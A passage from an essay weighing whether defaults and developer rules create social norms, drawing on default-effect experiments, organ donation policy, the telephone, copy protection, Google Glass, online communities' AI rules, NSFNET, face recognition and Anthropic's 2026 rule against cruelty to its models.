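When the charity was Greenpeace, which Everett and colleagues expected people to be less willing to support, fewer people gave (23% against 11%). The default still changed participants' guesses about how many others would give, but it no longer reliably changed their beliefs about what others approve of. Defaults apparently have less effect on people's sense of what is right when they already have opinions about the cause.

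Everett and colleagues then used a pre-ticked box, like those on many web forms. They report that 81% gave when giving was the default and 19% when keeping the money was. Those figures are hard to believe as donation rates. With 141 people in the analysis, a gap that wide should produce a chi-square statistic, which measures how far a result departs from chance, of about 54, but the printed value is 19.44. The numbers fit well if the percentages are shares of everyone who gave, for example if 30 of the 37 donors were in one group and seven in the other. The donation rates would then be roughly 43% and 10%, which is still the biggest gap in the paper but about half the reported gap.

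A fourth experiment, with 136 people, produced the most interesting result for norms. Participants read about a fictional Swedish scheme in which taxpayers could give an extra 5% to charity, either by default or by opting in. Afterwards, each could share out a real bonus of up to a dollar, with no default. Those who had read about the opt-out version gave 43 cents on average, and the others gave 29. The default's effect had carried over to a different decision, which dislike of effort alone cannot explain.

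What carried over is less certain. The two groups did not differ in how much they supported the scheme, and nobody asked them about norms. They may have inferred a standard from the Swedish default, or may simply have been thinking about generosity. The other three experiments measured norms only after people had decided, so some participants may have given first and then told themselves that most people would. Only the belief about what others do consistently accounted for the default's effect. The belief about what the researchers wanted, which is implied endorsement in the strict sense, changed with the default but did not explain the giving. Everett and colleagues don't think this disproves implied endorsement, since people may care more about a government's opinion than about that of strangers running an online survey.

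### Change of meaning

A default can also change what people infer about someone from their choice. Donating organs looks generous where people must sign up, but ordinary where everyone counts as a donor unless they object. Not donating stands out only under the second rule. This mechanism is the closest to a norm because it affects how people judge one another.

Shai Davidai, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross tested it in 2012. Americans read about a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out policy and rated how donating there compared with other good deeds. As Everett and colleagues summarise the findings, people placed donation near giving half of one's wealth to charity at death under the opt-in policy, but near letting someone go ahead in a queue under the opt-out policy. Germans, who have to opt in, also attached more significance to donation than Austrians, who do not.

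Prices and penalties can change what an act means to people in the same way. Krijnen and colleagues retell the case of an Israeli day care centre where more parents collected their children late after it introduced a fine for doing so. The researchers suspected that the fine had turned a discourtesy into a service parents could pay for. An AI company that sells a use it previously refused might have a similar effect, though that is a guess.

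Newer results on organ donation are mixed. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, surveyed 435 Germans and Austrians and found that Austrians expected less social approval for donating, as the theory predicts. But in a randomised experiment with 1,721 people, the policy made no difference to expected approval. Another experiment, with 1,582 Germans, found that people who read about an opt-out policy felt more strongly that one ought to be a donor after death. This is some of the best evidence that a default can change an injunctive norm. However, the opt-out version also gave a registration rate of 99%, against 40% in the opt-in version, so people may have been responding to the number of donors rather than to the default.

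### Registered donors and actual donations

Organ donation is the standard example of a powerful default, and it also gives critics their strongest evidence. A 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared eleven European countries. About 98% of people in the seven opt-out countries counted as consenting, against about 15% in the four opt-in countries, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). In Johnson and Goldstein's accompanying experiment, 82% of participants chose to be donors when that was the default and 42% when it was not. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) replicated the experiment with 1,920 Americans and again found a clear effect.

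The 98% includes everyone who never objected, even people who had never heard of the policy. If the policy had made donation something people expect of each other, there should be more actual donors, partly because doctors in many opt-out countries still ask the relatives. Dallacker and colleagues counted deceased donors each year in five countries that had switched to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales). Donations were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch made no discernible difference, either immediately or gradually.

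Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million people, too little to distinguish from chance. Living donors, who usually give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%. In the surveys, people who learned that nearly everyone was a registered donor thought the supply of organs was taken care of and became less willing to give a kidney to a friend or stranger, though not to close family, which may explain the fall.

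This finding complicates the defenders' case. Everett and colleagues found that a generous default made people more generous in the next task, whereas here a generous default made them less generous in a related one. Both results could be true, since people may have learned in the first case that giving is normal and in the second that their gift was not needed. But one can't assume that a norm learned from a default will spread to similar behaviour.

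*Does changing defaults save lives?* reports that consent and donation are both higher under presumed consent, and treats the default as one factor among many. A transplant also depends on trained surgeons, coordination between hospitals and the family's decision, so a flat donation rate doesn't prove that attitudes stayed the same. Defenders can therefore fairly say that the default may have changed a norm, but this argument isn't evidence that it did.

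### Home video recording and the camera shutter

Sony's Betamax, a home video recorder, illustrates the argument that defaults set norms. It could tape any broadcast, even while its owner was out, and Sony had built in nothing to stop people from copying films. The film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976. A trial court sided with Sony in 1979, and an appeals court sided with the studios in 1981. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that taping a free broadcast to watch later was fair use. It also held that Sony could sell the machine because it was capable of substantial uses that did not infringe copyright.

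The defenders stress the order of events. Sony decided what the machine would allow, owners formed habits around it, and those habits became evidence. The majority relied on surveys from both sides showing that most owners mainly taped programmes to watch later. By then, millions of Americans would have been surprised to hear that they were doing anything wrong.

But people may have accepted home recording before Sony sold its video recorder. They already taped music at home, and a House of Representatives committee wrote in 1971 that Congress did not intend to stop private home recording of music. Some copyright owners didn't mind home taping either, and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers testified that he was happy for families to tape his programme. A record button is also a weak default, since the owner has to press it. Sony probably extended an existing tolerance to a new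 and much more valuable kind of copying. That extension still matters, and the law would have worked against it if one more Supreme Court justice had voted the other way.

The Japanese camera phone is a better example of a default in the strict sense. In November 2000 the mobile operator J-Phone began selling a Sharp phone that could take and email pictures. Phones sold in Japan came to make a shutter sound that owners cannot turn off in the ordinary settings. Operators and manufacturers adopted the sound without any legal requirement, to discourage covert photography, especially of women on trains and escalators. Police dealt with offenders under local nuisance ordinances, and a national offence of covert sexual photography, which does not regulate phones, took effect only in July 2023.

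The shutter sound has lasted for a quarter of a century as a private default without legal backing, and foreign firms such as Apple have gone along with it. Even so, it did not create the norm against covert photography. People already found the practice disgusting, and the companies acted because of that. The sound helped bystanders enforce the norm by alerting the people who might object. A visible label on AI-made pictures would work more like the shutter sound than like a refusal, which only the user sees.

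The default may have taught people something else, that a phone camera should make a sound. South Korea offers a rough check, because an industry standard there has called for a similar sound since 2004. In a 2023 online poll of 3,851 people by the country's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, about 85% wanted users to be able to turn the sound off. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is probably too high. Still, after nearly twenty years with the sound, a great many Koreans did not think it should be compulsory.

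### Haste, distrust and repetition

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) presents the evidence against a 2013 claim by three researchers that default effects are "both powerful and law-like". Of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, 46 were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the opposite effect. Nearly all of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues confirmed the organ donation result but could not reproduce a well-known default effect on whether people agree to receive health surveys, where the wording of the question mattered instead.

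The effect of a default also seems to depend on how long people take to decide. White and colleagues ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and combined them with four pilot studies. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that a default favouring the desired action helped when people decided quickly, but that the advantage was trivial or nonexistent when they took longer. People use most software in a hurry, so defaults may still affect how they use it. But people usually argue about what is acceptable at more length, in families, staff rooms and newspapers, and by then a default's advantage may have disappeared.

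Some defaults provoke open resistance. In 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament narrowly passed a bill to make everyone an organ donor unless they objected. In the following month about 40 times as many people as usual registered as non-donors, including some who had earlier agreed to donate. Krijnen and colleagues think these people saw the change as an attempt at coercion. They also note that defaults fail or backfire when people distrust whoever set them, as when a shop enrols customers in an expensive upgrade. This suggests that users are likely to distrust a default AI feature that makes the developer money.

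Defenders can fairly reply that the Dutch surge was temporary and that the policy took effect in 2020. Krijnen and colleagues expect people to stop asking about a default's purpose once they regard it as normal. A noticeable change prompts these questions, and someone opening a chatbot for the first time has no earlier default to compare it with.

Proponents can make a similar point about the variation between studies. Defaults have their largest effects on consumer choices, and the researchers' summary for Columbia Business School attributes much of the variation to how strongly people hold their preferences. *Default pull* (Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people facing an unfamiliar decision read a default as guidance on what they ought to do. Many uses of AI are unfamiliar consumer choices, such as whether to let an assistant answer a friend's message. Defaults should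 have the most influence on these choices and little on matters such as cheating or fraud, where people already have firm views.

The hardest objection to answer is that a one-off choice is not a norm. Someone who ticks a box about 50 cents need not disapprove of those who leave it blank. In these experiments, researchers did not ask participants what they thought of such people, or follow up a month later. Everett and colleagues leave open how far their effect would continue outside the experiment, and they tested for transfer only minutes later. Defenders reply that a person may meet the same AI default thousands of times, and that millions of others may meet it too. This repetition could build a shared expectation like the one in the email example. It could equally make people stop noticing the default, so that they follow it for years without forming any view of those who don't.

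## The case that norms form independently of what developers allow

People already have opinions about cheating, privacy, manners and honest work when they open a new product. Those who think norms form independently of developers believe that users judge the product by these opinions, settle among themselves whatever the opinions don't cover, and treat the developer's rules as one opinion among many.

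### Where norms come from, if not from the maker

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that a device has no settled purpose until the groups who care about it agree on one. Athletic young men prized the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because riding it took nerve, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. The makers of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and wanted the tyre only once it proved faster. Pinch and Bijker treat the maker as one group among several. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can be a tutor to a parent and a cheating machine to a teacher, and its developer can't settle which it is by changing a setting. The political theorist Langdon Winner later objected that this approach overlooks people who have no say in the outcome. The approach also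 explains what a device is for better than it explains what people think is right.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in her work on privacy that each social setting has its own rules about who may pass on what information, about whom, and on what terms. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking but may not tell the patient's employer, and a machine that makes it easier to tell the employer doesn't make it acceptable. Nissenbaum favours a setting's established rules unless someone shows that a new practice serves the setting better. On this view, the norms for AI in a clinic or classroom mostly exist already. But this is partly a view about how people ought to judge new technology, and they may not judge it that way.

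Some questions about AI have no established rule, but experiments show that groups can settle on a convention with nobody in charge. In a 2015 study by the physicist Andrea Baronchelli and the sociologist Damon Centola, pairs of strangers online saw a photograph of a face and earned money if both typed the same name for it. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing. The group settled on a single name when anyone could be paired with anyone, but several local names survived when people were paired only with their neighbours in a network. In 2018 Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues planted participants who always used a rival name, and the rest of the group switched once the planted participants made up about a quarter of it.

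These experiments give only limited support to the view that norms form independently of what developers allow. The groups produced a convention with no disapproval attached, since nobody thinks worse of a person for typing "Emma" instead of "Sophie". And a popular assistant that behaves the same way in every conversation looks a good deal like the planted minority, which never gave in. Baronchelli himself, writing about AI norms in 2024, treats spontaneous agreement as only one route to a norm, alongside formal authorities and informal institutions, and worries that AI changes faster than norms can form.

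Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a general theory of appropriateness in 2024, in which people decide how to behave by asking, often without noticing, what someone like them does in a situation like this one. The answer differs between communities, changes over time and is partly arbitrary, and other people enforce it by approving and disapproving. No single standard of behaviour can therefore suit every AI system, since jokes that are fine from a comedy-writing tool would be wrong from a customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to adapt to local standards, which suggests that developers have some power to impose a standard of their own.

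If norms form independently, people should keep approving of things a maker discourages, reject things a maker promotes, and reach opposite verdicts on the same product in different places. Historical evidence supports the first two predictions, and evidence from online communities supports the third.

### The telephone

After Alexander Graham Bell introduced his telephone in March 1876, companies at first sold it mainly for business, as Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* recounts. Doctors and drugstores used it to handle orders, and business owners had one at home so people could reach them quickly. One early critic warned against using it for the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line.

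The sociologist Claude Fischer, the main historian of this episode, thinks the industry misunderstood the telephone. Its early leaders came from the telegraph business and assumed that people would use the telephone the same way. In WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer describes how companies used notices in telephone directories to tell customers that a proper call was functional and quick. The companies also had practical reasons to discourage long calls. Operators connected each call by hand, and where customers paid a flat monthly rate, a long chat occupied the line without earning anything extra.

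In 1909 a manager in Seattle listened in on calls through a residential exchange and classed 30% of them as "idle gossip". They lasted seven and a half minutes on average. He classed another 15% as social invitations, so nearly half of the calls were sociable. The figures come from one man's sorting of calls at one exchange, and household lines probably carried more chat than office lines. Even so, they show that many customers were ignoring the companies' advice and that the companies knew it.

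Advertising then began to reflect how customers were using the telephone. A Californian firm told readers in 1911 that its telephone was "a Blessing to the Farmer's Wife". A Bell advertisement of 1921 described a family that caught up on gossip by telephone every Thursday night, and a 1931 Bell sales manual said that friendships do not last long on letters alone. Fischer dates the industry's change of mind to the 1920s, so the 1911 advertisement was probably ahead of its time. He attributes the change to Americans buying cars much faster than telephones, largely for pleasure, and to new leaders from marketing and journalism at AT&T, the Bell System's parent company. One of these leaders told a private conference that the companies had behaved like a car industry telling customers not to drive on Sundays.

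Opinion about telephone manners also changed. In 1901 the etiquette writer Annie Randall White wrote that inviting someone to dinner by telephone was "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". By the 1920s Emily Post, the best-known American authority on etiquette, accepted such invitations and gave custom as the reason. Etiquette advice is better evidence of approval than the number of calls, because etiquette writers were telling readers what other people would think of them.

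Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, concludes that consumers alone turned the telephone into a means of socializing, despite the industry's resistance. He makes the same argument in his book *America Calling*, using company documents, advertisements, statistics and a study of three towns in northern California. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, finds the argument well supported but questions how Fischer selected some of the documents.

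"Alone" is too strong, because companies gave customers considerable training. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a paper on the years from 1880 to 1920, argues that this training largely worked. Many people ignored the rules, but by the 1920s Americans answered the ring promptly and followed a script when they spoke. In *The Call of the Future*, Vanderbilt largely credits Bell's marketing for the telephone's widening uses, and quotes an advertisement in which Bell boasted that it had "created the need" for the telephone. The advertisement ran in 1909, the year of the Seattle manager's complaint, and is mostly evidence of how Bell wanted to look. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if companies taught people how to make a call while people decided what to call about. Callers had their own reasons to learn to answer promptly and speak clearly, but no reason to stop talking to their friends.

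Price also explains part of the change in telephone use. *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, a 2000 survey of communication technologies, estimates that unlimited local service in New York a century earlier cost $20 a month, as large a share of earnings as $2,000 a month would have been in 2000. It puts American use at about one call per person every ten days in 1900 and seven every ten days in 1930. Few households could have afforded to chat much at 1900 prices, whatever advice the directory printed, so part of the apparent change in manners was due to falling prices.

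The more serious difficulty in applying this case to AI is that the telephone companies could do little to enforce their directory notices, which resembled a usage policy. The telephone carried gossip as readily as an order for medicine. Someone who believes that defaults set norms could therefore cite the telephone as support, since an open line was the default and sociable calling became normal. The case is good evidence that people ignore written advice when a device lets them do what they like, but it doesn't show whether sociable calling would still have become normal if the telephone had cut off such calls.

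### Locks on music and films

Copy protection is closer to an AI model's refusal. Film studios encrypted DVDs from the late 1990s, and the first large online music shops sold songs in formats that limited copying. A 1998 American law made it illegal to bypass these protections, but programmers still published a way around the DVD encryption in 1999.

The locks did not persuade people that copying was wrong. In 2003 the Pew Internet and American Life Project, a survey organisation, found that about two-thirds of Americans who downloaded music did not care whether it was under copyright. Record companies began suing individual downloaders that September, and by the end of the year the share of American internet users who told Pew that they downloaded music had fallen from 29% to 14%. Some had stopped, and others had probably stopped admitting it. Within a few months the lawsuits had made people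 afraid of being caught, which years of locks had not done. In 2007 Steve Jobs, whose company Apple ran the largest online music shop, publicly urged the record companies to drop the locks, and by 2009 Apple was selling its whole music catalogue without them. The sellers had adjusted to their customers, as the second position predicts.

Copy protection is a poor way to teach people that copying is wrong, for reasons that need not apply to AI. It gives no explanation, and it stops someone making a spare copy for the car as well as a pirate. It was also applied inconsistently. Jobs pointed out that in 2006 record companies sold over 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs and fewer than 2 billion online with copy protection, so the same song might be protected in one shop and unprotected in another. An AI model can explain why it declines a request, and most of the models that Li and colleagues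 tested gave a moral reason. So although copy protection shows that blocking an act for years need not make people disapprove of it, it can't show how people respond to a refusal that comes with an argument.

### Google Glass

Google openly endorsed Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, but failed to make wearing it normal. It launched Glass in 2012 with skydivers and put it on models at New York Fashion Week, then sold an early version for $1,500.

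People decided for themselves whether Google Glass was acceptable. A Seattle bar announced a ban in March 2013, before most Americans could have bought a pair. Wearers became known as "Glassholes", and in early 2014 Google itself used the word in a list of advice asking them not to be creepy or rude. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015 and later offered a version for factories and other workplaces. Bystanders mainly objected that they couldn't tell whether the camera was on, the same worry behind the shutter sound on Japanese phones. They were applying an older norm about covert filming to a new device.

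But Glass may have failed for reasons other than disapproval. It was expensive, its battery ran down quickly, and it did little that a phone could not. That disapproval has not lasted very well either. Meta and the maker of Ray-Ban sunglasses have since sold millions of camera glasses that look almost like ordinary ones and show a small light while recording. Perhaps people had become used to strangers filming them with phones, or perhaps they had mostly minded how odd Glass looked. Sales don't show which explanation is right, because the people who buy camera glasses are not the people being filmed.

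### Seventeen painters in China

For AI, the best evidence that the people around a user change that user's attitudes comes from a small five-year study. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021, before good image generators existed, to 2025. Eleven were professionals and six were hobbyists. Each year the painters rated, from 0 to 10, how positive they felt about using generative AI in creative work.

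| Year | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.18 |
| 2022 | 1.20 |
| 2023 | 5.07 |
| 2024 | 8.07 |
| 2025 | 7.57 |

The painters liked AI least in 2022, when AI images were first filling their forums. In that year's interviews they used words such as "ugly" and "trash" 155 times, compared with 34 times in 2023 and almost never in 2024. They often explained the change by talking about other people. One felt out of touch in 2022 because colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat. Another recalled in 2023 that people had laughed at AI drawings a year earlier and said, "Nobody finds it strange anymore." A third reported in 2024 that clients might ask why a painter had not used AI for concept sketches. Having to explain why you work by hand is a sign that a norm has formed.

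Developers also contributed to this, through the quality of their models rather than their rules. The painters' rating of how well AI could reproduce artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, and several said the images had become good. Colleagues might never have posted AI drafts so freely if the drafts had stayed ugly. Professionals ended up more favourable than hobbyists, at nearly 8 against about 6, as we would expect if clients and employers were applying pressure. But that comparison rests on eight people, and professionals may also have been more favourable because they gained more from working faster.

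The study's records contain errors. Meng and colleagues write that 13 painters completed the last two rounds, but the averages reported for those years are only possible with 14. They also quote a painter in 2025 whom their table lists as having left after 2022. But the rise in approval is too large for missing painters to explain. Even if the three or four who left had all rated AI at zero in 2025, the average would still have been about 6. The argument about who changed the painters' minds relies mostly on quotations about clients and colleagues, which are harder to check.

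Colleagues and clients had come to expect painters to use AI, but the painters did not approve of everything about it, and whether its use was fair remained unsettled. Their rating of the need to settle copyright and authorship rose from 7.82 in 2021 to 9.57 in 2024 and 2025, even as their objections to the tools faded. By 2025 some had set limits of their own, such as always painting a character's face by hand. One painter had gone from finishing one game drawing a week to three a day but was earning barely more. Another described friends quarrelling over whether a real artist must reject AI altogether.

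### Communities that write their own AI rules

Online communities provide a clearer comparison because their members have access to the same AI products but write very different rules. *AI Rules?* (2024) examined the posted rules of more than 300,000 public communities on Reddit, a site where volunteers moderate each forum. Few had a rule about AI, but the number that did roughly doubled in about a year. These rules were more common in large communities and in those about art or celebrities, and moderators often cited concerns about quality and authenticity to justify them. Some forums banned answers written by ChatGPT, and one allowed AI posts only at weekends.

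*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), which studied creative communities on Reddit, describes forums that ban all AI-generated artwork and others that limit it to, for example, one post per user per week. The forum r/aiArt forbids members to question whether someone made an image with AI, and r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work. Images from the same generator can therefore be banned in one forum and required in another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a product's behaviour sets one general standard.

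However, people choose which forums to join, so the rules may only reflect opinions members already held. Most Reddit communities have no AI rule, which may only mean that the subject has never come up.

Wikipedia's editors have restricted AI writing more than most groups have. In August 2025 the English-language edition let administrators immediately delete any article with clear signs of unreviewed chatbot text, such as invented references or a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. In March 2026 it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as light copy-editing. Editors justified these rules by citing older ones, above all that every statement must have a source readers can check. Strong objections from editors also led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to pause a trial of AI-written summaries above articles in June 2025.

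Bluesky, a social network that gives its users more control than most, released an AI tool called Attie in early 2026 to help people build their own feeds. It soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. News reports attributed this to an anti-AI user base, but *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users' opinions were more specific. Between June and August 2026, the researchers asked 20 people who used Bluesky or the similar network Mastodon about seven possible uses of generative AI, from correcting a post's spelling to writing the whole post. People drew the line in different places, and the same person often weighed different things for different uses. They cared about how a feature was introduced as well as what it did. Twelve of the 20 had technical experience with these networks and all had volunteered,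 so the interviews show how people reason about AI but not how many hold each view.

These communities were nearly all reacting to something a developer had done. No forum needed a weekend rule for AI posts before image generators became cheap and easy to use, and nobody could block Attie until Bluesky released it. So developers strongly influence which questions communities face, and when, even if they don't control the answers. They also affect which answers a community can enforce. One of the Chinese painters said in 2023 that many AI works were already hard to tell from human ones, and moderators can't remove AI works they don't recognise. If image generators marked their output in a way that was hard to remove, a forum could keep a ban it would otherwise have to abandon.

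Communities like these also have moderators who can delete a post or expel a member. Much everyday use of AI takes place where nobody has that power, as when someone asks a chatbot to write a letter of condolence. The person who receives the letter may never learn how it was written, and so never get the chance to object.

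## The case that defaults matter only when rivals, users or law take them up

American telephone companies gave up their advice against gossip within a few decades, while the shutter sound on Japanese phones has lasted about 25 years. People who hold the middle position explain the difference by how others responded. Telephone customers did not want to keep their calls short. In Japan, rival phone makers copied the sound, and the public already hated covert photography.

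On this account, a developer that forbids or refuses a use of AI acts as a norm entrepreneur, and its rule is only a proposal. Rivals may copy the rule, users may start holding one another to it, or lawmakers may make it compulsory, as they have begun to do with apps that undress people in photographs. Otherwise, the rule lasts only as long as the developer finds it worth keeping and has little effect on what people think. On this view, a company can start a norm, but its product cannot establish one by itself, however many people use it.

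### Companies as norm entrepreneurs

In his 1996 article *Social Norms and Social Roles*, Cass Sunstein observed that people often follow norms they privately dislike because it is hard to be the only one who stops. A norm entrepreneur makes stopping easier by breaking with the norm publicly or gathering others who want to, and if enough people join in, a norm that looked solid can collapse quickly. This kind of entrepreneur needs an audience that already half agrees. When a company appears to have changed people's minds, it may only have made it easier for them to act on what they already thought.

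Researchers on international norms long treated companies mainly as targets for campaigners. In *The Role of Business in Global Governance* (2010), the political scientists Annegret Flohr, Lothar Rieth, Sandra Schwindenhammer and Klaus Dieter Wolf asked instead when companies help make norms.

Microsoft has tried to set norms for how governments behave online. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty in which governments would promise not to attack civilians or private companies online. *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (2018), by Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato, analyses Microsoft's efforts as a case of a private company acting as a norm entrepreneur. In April 2018, 34 technology companies signed a related pledge not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. Governments, whose behaviour Microsoft most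 wanted to change, have not adopted the treaty. They had a reason to be wary of Microsoft's motives, since its customers suffer when governments exploit flaws in its software.

Smith argued for the norm in public and asked others to sign up to it. An AI developer that adds a line to its usage policy does much less, because it asks only its own customers to accept the rule. If defaults matter only when rivals, users or law take them up, most such lines should have no effect on what society treats as normal.

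### NSFNET and the ban on commercial traffic

The early internet had a usage policy too. In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency that funds research, sponsored the network NSFNET. Its backbone, a set of fast long-distance lines, connected the regional networks that served universities. NSF let these networks use the backbone without charge and, in return, restricted the traffic. According to Kahin (1990), in the Harvard workshop report *Commercialization of the Internet*, a draft policy in force from 1988 required all use of the backbone to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990 an interim policy changed the purpose to support for "research and education in and among academic institutions" through access to unique resources and opportunities to collaborate.

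Kahin treated the two versions as otherwise the same, but the new words changed what staff did. Before the change, they asked any plainly commercial organisation whether it would use the network directly for research. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls that they stopped asking afterwards, to general relief. Presumably a company could now count as one of the resources that academics wanted to reach. Curran first dated the change to 1991 and then found the wording in Kahin's report, so practice may have changed some months after the text did.

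NSF was mostly protecting a subsidy. Congestion had driven users off the backbone before an upgrade in 1988, traffic was growing by 15–20% a month, and a free public network that carried business traffic would have competed unfairly with private ones. Kahin also quotes a federal plan of May 1989 under which industry would eventually take over from the government, so NSF already expected to drop the rule.

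NSF and other agencies made exceptions from early on. Cerf (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, describes getting federal permission in 1988 to link MCI Mail, a commercial email service, to the internet, and making the connection in the summer of 1989. Other commercial email providers also got permission. NSF reviewed, case by case, whether firms could market their services to universities over the network. Few firms tried, which Kahin attributes partly to their uncertainty about how to sell in that environment and partly to the regional networks' unease about the usage rules. The policy thus discouraged some trade that it would have allowed.

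Meanwhile, companies built networks that did not depend on the backbone. UUNET and PSI sold internet connections to businesses, and in 1991 they and a Californian network, CERFnet, set up an exchange where they could pass commercial traffic without using NSFNET. The organisations that ran the backbone for NSF, including IBM and the telephone company MCI, created a venture called ANS. Its commercial arm sold business traffic over the same lines, so some of the rule's enforcers were making money from it. Curran recalled, in the exchange with Cerf, that this commercial arm took care to remind the regional networks that purely commercial networks did not belong on NSFNET, and that it had a service for sale that could carry such traffic.

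In June 1992, NSF (1992) set out the policy in eleven points. It allowed announcements of new products for research or teaching, "but not advertising of any kind". The policy bound only the backbone, and NSF expected the connecting networks to write their own. That October, Congress allowed NSF to support networks that also carried other traffic, if this would help research and education. In April 1995 NSF retired the backbone, and commercial carriers took over its traffic. The ban on advertising had nothing left to apply to, so nobody had to repeal it. The carriers wanted business customers and had no reason to copy it.

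By then, users had shown which part of the rule they cared about. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, advertised their help with the American green card lottery in several thousand discussion groups on Usenet, a system of public message boards, regardless of what each group was about. Readers' complaints overwhelmed the computers of the lawyers' internet provider, which closed their account, and a Norwegian programmer wrote software to delete their later posts. NSF had no part in any of this. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had earned them about $100,000 and published a book telling others how to do the same.

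In October 1994 the online magazine HotWired ran some of the first banner advertisements on the web, and no comparable revolt followed. Within a few years advertising was ordinary, but the norm against sending people unwanted messages in bulk outlived NSFNET. Internet providers wrote it into their terms, and volunteers published blacklists of offenders. Lawmakers later backed it with a European directive in 2002 that required senders of marketing email to get consent first, and an American law in 2003 that required them to let recipients opt out. Spammers still send enormous quantities of email, but almost nobody defends them, so the norm meets at least half of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test for a stable norm.

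This history supports the middle position, since the part of the rule that gained new backers lasted and the part that gained none did not. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. NSF always meant the ban on commerce to be temporary, and the objection to bulk advertising is older than NSF's policy. In 1978 a salesman at Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to several hundred users of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and drew angry complaints. The Usenet readers of 1994 may have been defending their own etiquette, and might have done so without any NSF rule.

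### Face recognition

Google's refusal to release a face recognition tool is closer to what AI developers do now, because Google had the technology and chose to withhold it. In 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that Google had built a way to identify people from photographs but had not released it for fear of how people might use it. Two years later Google banned face recognition apps from Glass.

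Facebook set a different limit. By 2011 it was suggesting friends' names in photographs that users uploaded, with the feature on by default, but it did not let users identify strangers. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), found that Facebook engineers had built a prototype that could do so, but that the company had never released it. So for most of the decade, two of the firms best placed to sell such a tool held back.

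Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, copied photographs from social networks and other public websites so that a customer could upload a picture of a face and see where else it appeared online. When Hill revealed this in January 2020, Clearview had about 3 billion photographs and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the past year. Its founders did not need Google's resources, because researchers had published much of the science. Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop copying from their sites, to little effect.

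The refusal had not persuaded the public that face recognition was wrong in general. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults trusted the police to use the technology responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. Trust depended on who was using the technology, as Nissenbaum's account of privacy would predict.

Law did more than Google's example to restrain the companies. In 2008, three years before Schmidt spoke, Illinois began requiring firms to get consent before collecting face data, so its lawmakers were not copying Google's refusal. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under that law. In November 2021 it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people, although over a third of its daily users had opted in. In 2022 Clearview settled another case under the same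 law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, though it still sells to the police.

By early 2026 people could use face recognition in many consumer products, but seldom to identify a stranger. Apple and Google group a customer's own photos by face. In December 2025 Amazon's Ring added an optional feature to its video doorbells that recognises regular visitors, but did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, which have stricter rules. AI developers had carried the older refusal to identify strangers into chatbots. OpenAI, for example, trained the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images not to name people from their faces. But anyone could pay for PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for a face, and in 2024 two Harvard students connected it to Meta's camera glasses to identify passers-by. In February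 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year.

The largest consumer companies had refused to name strangers for about fifteen years. Copying one another's refusal probably helped, since each would have found it harder to hold out while a rival was selling the product. But these companies also had famous brands and a lot of money to lose in court, and either could explain their caution without any norm. Clearview had neither, and its participation was critical if the refusal was to stop strangers from being identified.

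### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October 2026, bans users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models. Almost nobody had proposed such a rule for a commercial product before. It took effect on 12 November. Anthropic means it for extreme cases, in which someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction, and testing or research. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) notes that the clause is in the same list as bans on bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals.

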